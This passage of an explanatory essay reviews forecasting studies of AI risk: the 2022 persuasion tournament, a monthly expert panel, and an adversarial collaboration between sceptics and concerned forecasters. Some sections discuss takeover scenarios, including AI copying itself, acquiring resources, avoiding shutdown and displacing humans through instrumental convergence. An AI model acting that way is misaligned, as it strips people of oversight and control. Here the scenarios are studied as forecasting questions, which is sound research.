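Nobody can yet check a forecast about AI in 2100, so the obvious way to decide whose to trust is to look at each forecaster's record on questions that have already been settled. In the largest test of this idea so far, a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, participants who forecast the next three years well were about as worried about extinction as those who forecast them badly. Their short-term accuracy therefore didn't help decide between higher and lower estimates of extinction risk.

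### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. (Some summaries reverse the two numbers, but that would leave only 80 superforecasters, and 88 answered the main questions about AI.) They estimated the risk of various disasters by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered dozens of questions with earlier deadlines. Over four stages, they discussed their forecasts in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised both.

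The organisers offered rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Accuracy is difficult to reward when a forecast can't be checked until 2100, and impossible to reward if humanity goes extinct. For forecasts about years after 2030, they therefore used "reciprocal scoring", in which each person also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best.

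Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts. A catastrophe here means AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
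| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, and few people changed their minds even though participants could earn money by persuading others.

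Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that such disagreement would be puzzling among Aumann's ideal reasoners. It is less puzzling, they argue, if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when events won't soon prove them wrong. As support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. This pattern doesn't prove bias, since anyone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses humans would forecast the same way. They also found that these believers overestimated how worried everyone else was, which is better evidence of bias.

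There are also more mundane explanations. Participants argued in written comments, mostly with strangers who used anonymous usernames. One recalled waiting over a week for replies and forgetting the subject in the meantime. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, said that the organisers spread the discussion over too many questions, and that he never noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his account.

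A survey after the tournament gives a rough check on that guess. The organisers asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median thus fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. On a log scale, that closes less than a fifth of the gap, so most of the dispute seems to be about what happens once AGI exists. McCluskey may still be partly right, because people who agree that AGI will arrive can disagree about how far AI will advance beyond it.

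The experts' median forecast partly reflects who volunteered. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who had thought more about such risks or were more used to probabilities.

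Alexander, who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, asked in his 2023 review whether the tournament meant he had to lower that estimate. Under the equal weight view, he should have moved most of the way toward the forecasters' estimates, since both groups disagreed with him. He lowered his only to between 20% and 25%, largely because McCluskey's description of the sceptics' arguments didn't impress him. He also noticed that the superforecasters had expected the most expensive AI training run to cost $35 million by 2024, while a leak suggested that GPT-4 had already cost $63 million.

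### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the scores. The AI outcomes surprised both groups, especially the superforecasters. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
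|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is a modest reason to prefer the experts' view of short-term AI progress. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, so if the outcomes were independent, together they would be 65 times as likely on the experts' view. But they are far from independent, because all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected, which makes them closer to one surprise than to four.

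The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Experts on both AI and climate technology expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Perhaps people who choose to work on a technology tend to be optimistic about how fast it will advance, and that optimism happened to be justified for AI.

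Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. The superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

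Neither group's typical member did better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation. It may have done slightly better than predicting no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. Combining forecasts helped far more than picking the better group would have, which is probably the most useful result for a reader choosing between forecasters.

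### What the missing correlation means

The institute also divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their views on long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero, for AI and for the other dangers. So neither side can say that the better forecasters agree with it. In particular, results on these 38 questions don't support dismissing AI risk on the grounds that forecasters with good records dismiss it.

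Nobody knows who is right about 2100, so the researchers could only compare people's short-term accuracy with their opinions about 2100. The result therefore doesn't show that skill at short-term forecasting is useless for the long term.

A real link between skill and opinion could also be hidden by luck. Suppose that better forecasters really are less worried about extinction, with a correlation of −0.4, but only a tenth of the variation in people's scores reflects skill. The expected correlation between scores and worry is then:

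−0.4 × √0.1 ≈ −0.13

With 169 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.15 in size to be statistically significant, so the study would probably not detect this one. These figures are invented, but 38 questions on a few subjects are a small sample for measuring anyone's skill.

The questions were also a poor test of the dispute about AI. Many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which is why the simple rules did so well. A forecaster who always predicts no change would score well on such questions for years and then miss a transformation. The participants most and least concerned about AI also largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators, so the outcomes can do little to show which side is right.

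More questions come due in 2030, and the groups clearly disagree on at least one: whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one. As Alexander pointed out, the same asymmetry applies to extinction, since surviving to 2100 would barely distinguish a forecast of 0.4% from one of 3%.

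Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict what others will say, offer an earlier but unreliable indication. People with better scores gave lower estimates of risk. The median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure (16 people) and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts (five people). Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other, and they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. Their scores may therefore reflect familiarity with each other's views rather than skill at forecasting AI.

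For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute later brought together smaller groups with opposing views to look for the sources of the disagreement.

### A panel that answers every month

A single tournament can't show how forecasters respond as AI improves. In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks the same people for new forecasts every month for three years. The panel has 339 experts, made up of computer scientists, economists, AI industry workers and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer. Narayanan, who expects AI's effects to take decades, is a co-author of the paper.

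The experts' professions made little difference to their forecasts, and the economists were no more sceptical than the computer scientists. But individuals disagreed a great deal. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

In the first wave of questions, panellists estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Panellists answered the question again in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times.

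| Group | Average level, first wave | Average level, eighth wave | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

On average, the superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed half of the gap between them. In the first wave, they most often chose "technology of the decade" as the single likeliest level, and by the eighth they most often chose "technology of the century". Individual participants moved in both directions, with 15% raising their estimate by more than one level and 11% lowering it by more than one.

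The eighth wave also included a question about when AGI will arrive. The institute defined AGI as an AI system on the market that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both forecasts are conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster each thought this was 80% likely.

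The experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and dropping that assumption makes the date later. If the chance of arrival this century is 80%, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' figures put the conditional probability at 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so it reaches 62.5% around 2057. Anyone who compares the panel's 2050 with a median year from the *AI 2027* team should first add about seven years to the panel's date, then allow for the different definitions.

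The shortest-range forecast in that wave can already be partly checked. Panellists predicted the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any AI would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result exceeded the public's forecast and was within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

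The experts expected the figure to reach eight hours in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, which would take until early 2027 at the seven-month doubling time METR measured for 2019 to 2024. An individual model can be ahead of the trend, but the experts' date still implies a marked slowdown. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts both here and on AGI, so their reputation as the more sceptical group on AI is out of date.

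The panel's forecasts of risk depend heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined much as in the tournament, at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Those figures are close to the unconditional forecasts that the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts, respectively, gave in 2022. The match may be a coincidence, but the panel's estimates give its members good reason to revise their long-term forecasts as evidence on the speed of progress comes in, regardless of who predicted that speed best.

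### A vote reported as a probability

Murphy and colleagues misdescribed one figure in the panel's first report. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and writes prize-worthy novels. But the panel had estimated what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, first spotted the problem, and the blogger titotal explained why it matters.

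Three invented experts with quite different beliefs could all give the same answer:

| Expert | Chance that progress is rapid | How the panel will vote | Expected share voting "rapid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23% | Everyone gets it right | 23% |
| B | 0% | 23% call it rapid anyway | 23% |
| C | 10% | 80% say "rapid" if it is, 17% if it isn't | 23% |

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The organisers used squared error, which rewards giving the expected share. Under absolute error, expert A's best answer would have been 0%, because that would be exactly right 77% of the time.

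The institute corrected the report in November 2025 to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". The correction fixes the description but doesn't reveal how people understood the question when they answered, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Karger defended asking about votes because the institute can score such a forecast, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. That is a fair reason to ask about the vote, but the institute could also have asked for people's own probabilities, as titotal suggested, with little extra effort.

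The error affected one of the 18 questions. The later AGI question avoids the most serious part of this problem by asking for the probability of a single yes-or-no event, that a majority will agree.

### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous mathematical problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel's experts forecast in August and September 2025 that AI had a 10% chance of solving one of these problems, or substantially helping to solve it, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. In November 2026, AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

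Things with a 10% chance happen fairly often, so this result is weak evidence by itself, but the error is in the same direction as in the Olympiad forecasts. Some of the low forecasters had argued that the Olympiad was a poor guide, because its problems can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. One expert cited the president of the Clay institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. High forecasters often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems. Many forecasters discount such statements because they come from people with something to sell. That is usually sensible, but it would have misled them here.

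Other low forecasts partly reflected the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Many forecasters thought this made 2027 and even 2030 nearly impossible. If they took the question to require an award, the November 2026 proof came too late for 2027. They may have been right about the rules even if they badly misjudged how soon a proof would come.

The experts, superforecasters and public gave similar answers, so the proof is almost no help in deciding which group to trust, but it does distinguish between individuals. A quarter of the experts had put the chance at 50% or more by 2030, and another quarter at 10% or less. If the proof meets the terms of the 2030 question, those who said 50% or more have squared errors of at most 0.25, and those who said 10% or less have squared errors of at least 0.81, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

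### Forecasters who already expected fast progress

Respondents to the AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 were much more worried about AI than the panel. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results with the survey's organisers and the AI Futures Project, describes the 421 respondents as fairly junior. Half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. If enthusiasm for AI distorts short-term forecasts, these respondents should have overestimated its progress.

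| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
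| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Their forecasts were too high on only one of the five benchmarks, too low on two, and almost exactly right on the other two. Some of them answered after seeing early results from OpenAI's o3 model, which had already raised the best scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, so those forecasts were easier than the table suggests.

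Their largest error was on revenue, which reached nearly twice the amount they expected. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, and Epoch AI estimates that it should have been about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. It grew almost fivefold from Epoch AI's figure, so even a forecast of tripling from there, to $19.2 billion, would have been too low. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. The main measure they overestimated was public concern.

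People who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. So this survey, like the tournament, found no sign that either side of the long-term dispute is better at short-term forecasting. Epoch AI suggests this is partly because some people have long timelines since they think benchmarks are a poor measure of how useful an AI is, even if scores rise quickly. Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, disagree partly about how well benchmarks measure usefulness, so more accurate forecasts of benchmark scores won't settle their dispute. Revenue may be more informative, since it depends on whether customers find the models worth paying for.

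## What happens when people who disagree about AI risk argue for weeks?

Twenty-two people who disagreed about whether AI would destroy humanity spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 arguing about it. At the end their views still differed widely, although they could explain each other's reasons fairly well. They also agreed on some major questions, including whether AI will outperform people at most mental work this century.

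### Designing the test together

The study was an adversarial collaboration, a joint project by people with opposed views who agree in advance on how to investigate their dispute. The term comes from Daniel Kahneman, Tversky's co-author on the conjunction fallacy. Scientists who disagree usually run separate studies and then criticise each other's. Each side chooses tests that suit its own theory, so their disputes can last for decades. Kahneman wanted opponents to design the tests together. In 2003 he wrote that this would bring research closer to "the ideal of science as a cumulative social product".

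One successful adversarial collaboration took place before the term existed. In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez kept getting opposite results on whether people try harder to reach a goal they have helped to set. They designed new experiments together, with their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator, and traced most of the conflict to how each team assigned goals. Latham's team gave people a reason for the goal, while Erez's team just told them what it was. People who heard a reason did about as well as people who had helped to choose the goal.

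*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About a third said that they or their opponents had changed their minds, and about a quarter said that nobody had. The rest gave more complicated answers. One of them said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." Everyone who replied came from a project that had finished or nearly finished, so the survey probably makes the method look more successful than it is.

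AI risk is also a harder subject than goal-setting, since no experiment can show what will happen by 2100. Opponents can only look for earlier events that bear on the outcome, perhaps only weakly. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, describes a similar problem, where a test on which every theory makes a prediction may concern something peripheral to all of them.

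### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The Forecasting Research Institute planned the study as a follow-up to its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and experts had failed to persuade each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts. All 11 had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning.

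For the "concerned" group, the organisers wanted 11 people likely to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. This meant either extinction or a collapse that begins before 2100 and keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The organisers started with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the study, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

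The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Most of the discussion took place on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when forum exchanges became combative. The organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, on why AI could make this the most important century in history. Most sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The concerned group had no equivalent programme on the case for scepticism.

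| Risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

In percentage points, the gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth. As a ratio, it went from 250 to 1 to about 167 to 1, which closes only 7% of it on a logarithmic scale. The sceptics hardly moved as a group. Five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, and their mean fell although their median rose. (A tenth raised theirs only to correct a typing error.)

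In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised them, but argument may explain little of the change. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said they lowered theirs because politicians and the public were starting to take the dangers of AI seriously after GPT-4 came out in March. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and a fifth had come to think that AI might take over without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it. The sixth gave no reason. Members of this group had often said that particular new policies would barely change their forecasts, so they may not have been good at predicting what would change them.

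The narrow definition of catastrophe doesn't explain the gap either. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, a much broader outcome than extinction, the medians were 32% and 1%.

### Did they misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. Critics of the tournament had proposed the first. Alexander suspected that many of the participants had never properly absorbed the case for AI risk, and others thought the worried experts had spent too little time with thoughtful sceptics. If they were right, several weeks of close discussion should have brought the groups' views closer together.

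The amount of time they spent counts against this explanation, as does a final survey that asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants correctly reported that sceptics think extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is very hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Sceptics correctly reported that the other side thinks AI is improving fast, that giving it the right goals is a hard technical problem, and that competition makes companies careless.

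Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the explanation, which seems right, but their lists of arguments show some gaps in what each group thought the other believed. The sceptics argued, among other things, that 2100 is too soon for AI to be so dangerous, and that there is little reason to be confident an AI would want to harm people. Neither argument is on the list of what the concerned group thought sceptics believed, although at least one concerned participant praised the point that businesses will take a long time to adopt AI. The sceptics' account of the concerned position omitted the argument that survival itself requires many things to go right, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed. These omissions matter because later findings suggest that timing, the goals of AI and the choice of which outcome needs explaining are close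 to the centre of the dispute.

Some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group. A stricter test would have been for each group to write the other's case, and then to see whether the other group could tell it from one written by its own members.

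### Did they expect different things by 2030?

The groups might agree about what would make AI dangerous and disagree only about whether it will happen soon. If so, their forecasts of catastrophe should move close together when they assume that a particular event happens by 2030. To test this, the organisers asked them how likely dozens of possible events were, and how likely a catastrophe would be if each one happened.

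The groups disagreed about the next few years. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the American government would require companies to test AI systems before release, while the median sceptic gave 10%. But the median person on each side also said that such a law would not change their estimate of the risk, so this disagreement, though large and easy to settle, had no bearing on their main dispute.

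The best question for bringing the groups together was whether evaluators would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, remove about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents. They asked about only one event at a time, so several alarming events together might remove considerably more of it. On this evidence, different expectations for 2030 explain only a small part of the dispute.

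### The gap between 2045 and 2450

Perhaps surprisingly, both groups thought powerful AI was likely this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

They disagreed about what would happen next. The organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said "never". In follow-up discussions, sceptics gave reasons why centuries might pass between AI mastering most mental work and displacing humans. A long tail of important tasks could still need people, as developers of self-driving cars have found. Robots may improve much more slowly than software,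 and AI may run short of useful training data. Societies might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Members of the concerned group replied that an AI wouldn't need robots because it could act through people and computer systems.

A participant suggested asking about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

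| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned, median | Sceptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a total risk of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned group thinks that nearly all the danger comes this century, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. (Medians taken separately need not add up to 100%, and the sceptics' add up to nearly 110%.)

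This agreement is real but easy to exaggerate. The sceptics' 70% for the last row was higher than at least three-quarters of the concerned group's answers. The set also combines very different outcomes, so two people can give it the same probability even if one mostly fears extinction and the other misery. And nobody has a track record of forecasting as far ahead as the year 3000. Still, the answers do show that the sceptics weren't simply complacent about AI.

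Even for this century, the groups disagreed much more about some dangers than others. Their median probabilities that people would deliberately use AI to cause extinction by 2100 were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17. For AI itself intentionally causing extinction, the medians were 12% and 0.02%, a ratio of 600, so the dispute is largely about what goals AI will have.

Sceptics argued that an AI could have any of an enormous number of goals, few of which require getting rid of people. One said that a superintelligence might be just as happy doing pure mathematics. Another pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their kitchens but don't try to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Sceptics also argued that deception and violence have drawbacks, so a clever system might avoid them. The concerned participants answered that an AI could be fatal to people without hating them. Whatever its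 goal, it could use the energy and materials that people live on, and it might see people as a threat to its plans. This is the instrumental convergence argument, which Thorstad thinks its defenders haven't established. The sceptics similarly accepted that AI could behave this way but saw no demonstration that it probably would.

### Different ideas of good evidence

The fourth explanation is that the groups disagree about how the world works and what counts as evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. Both agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this to the claim that AI would kill everyone, while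 the concerned group applied it to the claim that people would survive alongside something much smarter than themselves.

One concerned participant noticed that both sides were doing the same calculation for opposite outcomes. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned group does the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive. Both get a small number. With five steps at 60% each, the sceptics' method gives an 8% chance of extinction and the concerned group's gives 92%. People seem to decide which outcome needs the chain of steps before they start multiplying, and the arithmetic can't settle whether they are right.

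This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the others, because it comes mainly from the organisers' reading of the discussions. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary raised the good objection that, although the concerned group put more trust in long theoretical arguments about AI, nobody checked whether its members trust such arguments on other subjects. If they don't, the difference is specific to AI and hardly one of worldview. Another reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record supports the opposite prediction.

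The clearest sign of a deeper division was whose opinions people trusted. For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved theirs. That wouldn't change the median sceptic's estimate. Sceptics would be influenced more if the typical superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk rose to 5%. This would also influence the concerned group, but much less.

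Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took a change of mind by someone they trusted as a sign of new evidence, much as Aumann's ideal reasoners would, rather than merely conforming. But the pattern also means that neither group treated the other as peers in Elga's sense, even after weeks of discussion. It could also delay a correction, because people in a circle who have similar doubts may all keep their views while they wait for the others to change first.

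### The same dispute on a podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) studies what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI. Unlike the institute's participants, who had to look for their differences, these guests mostly weren't talking to each other. A September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes. The researchers used language models to break down what each guest said about AI into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. They sorted the premises into five types: factual premises about what is true now, forecasts about what will be true, causal premises about why things happen, definitions, and value judgements.

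The models then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. When the two arguments in a pair conflicted, the models looked for the "root" disagreements, from which the others followed. If people were equally likely to disagree about every type of premise, each type's share of the root disagreements would match its share of the premises.

| Type of premise, in arguments about existential risk | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
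|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

People mostly disagreed about how AI will behave and what it will lead to, and less often about present facts or what is desirable. The few remaining disagreements were about definitions. One pair was Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people would get a second chance after a serious failure.

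The root disagreements were different in other disputes about AI. In arguments about jobs, nearly half were about forecasts. In arguments about AI companions, values and definitions seemed to matter more because people disagreed about what a real relationship is, but the sample was too small to be sure.

The podcast offers more data than a study of 22 people, but the advantage is smaller than it looks because its thousands of pairs reuse the same guests' arguments. Language models also did the sorting, and the types can be hard to tell apart. For example, the models classed as factual the question of whether past success in controlling technology is a guide to risks that allow no second chance. That dispute is about which precedents count, which the institute placed under worldviews.

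Truong and colleagues note that an adversarial collaboration between experts also found that the disagreement came from causal models and forecasts rather than moral conflict. If they mean the institute's study, it offers only limited support, because its participants were forecasting the probability of a defined event, which leaves little room for moral disagreement to appear. Values did come up when some participants said AI displacing humanity as the main force in the world wouldn't necessarily be bad.

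### Did the argument fail?

On one reading, the study shows that argument doesn't move informed people. The participants were capable and were paid to engage, yet the gap barely closed. Rosenberg and colleagues wonder how much of people's beliefs about AI comes from explicit reasons and how much from outlooks they can't easily put into words. A reader of the institute's summary concluded more harshly that if a complicated argument can't move smart people with good forecasting records even to 1% or 2%, it probably isn't good enough, especially when those who make it would be among the most important people in history if they were right. That would be more persuasive if good short-range forecasters were known to judge the distant future better, but the tournament showed no link between accuracy and views on long-term risk.

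The choice of participants further weakens the pessimistic reading. The organisers picked people because they disagreed strongly, and months of the tournament had already failed to persuade the sceptics. Anyone easy to persuade had probably left the pool by then. Newcomers changed their views most at the Harvard talk on AI risk, so the study may mostly show what happens to people who have heard the arguments before. The participants also had little new evidence to exchange, so those who started from different assumptions had little reason to converge.

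Each group had 11 people, so its median is a single person's answer, and even the modest fall from 25% to 20% could easily have come out differently. The study also had no comparison group of similar people who never talked to their opponents, so it can't show whether the news about AI in those two months was enough to produce the same fall.

Open Philanthropy's involvement may also have biased the result. It has funded a great deal of work on AI safety, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants, suggested readings for the sceptics and supplied one of the visiting experts. If this pushed the result towards alarm, the effect was small, because the sceptics stayed sceptical. A more likely problem is that the concerned group represented the worries of one social network. Worried machine-learning researchers from outside that network might have had different cruxes.

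The other reading, which is better supported, is that the study succeeded at locating the disagreement. These sceptics accepted that AI would eventually match people at most mental work, and they at least mostly understood the case for concern. Before the study, a reasonable observer could have guessed otherwise on either point. Both sides can now argue more precisely about what happens between AI mastering most mental work and AI running the world, and whether that takes years or centuries.

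Knowing where they differed didn't make the participants agree, but it may have made their disagreement less important in practice. Several sceptics said their own estimates were worryingly high. One thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity the same way they would to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

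## How can opponents find a question whose answer would move them?

The most useful question for two opponents is one that will be answered soon, that they would answer differently now, and whose answer would change what each of them thinks. Such questions are rare in disputes about AI. The organisers and participants of the 2023 study on AI risk came up with about 250 ideas for questions, but Rosenberg and colleagues found none that would settle much of the dispute.

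### Cruxes and double crux

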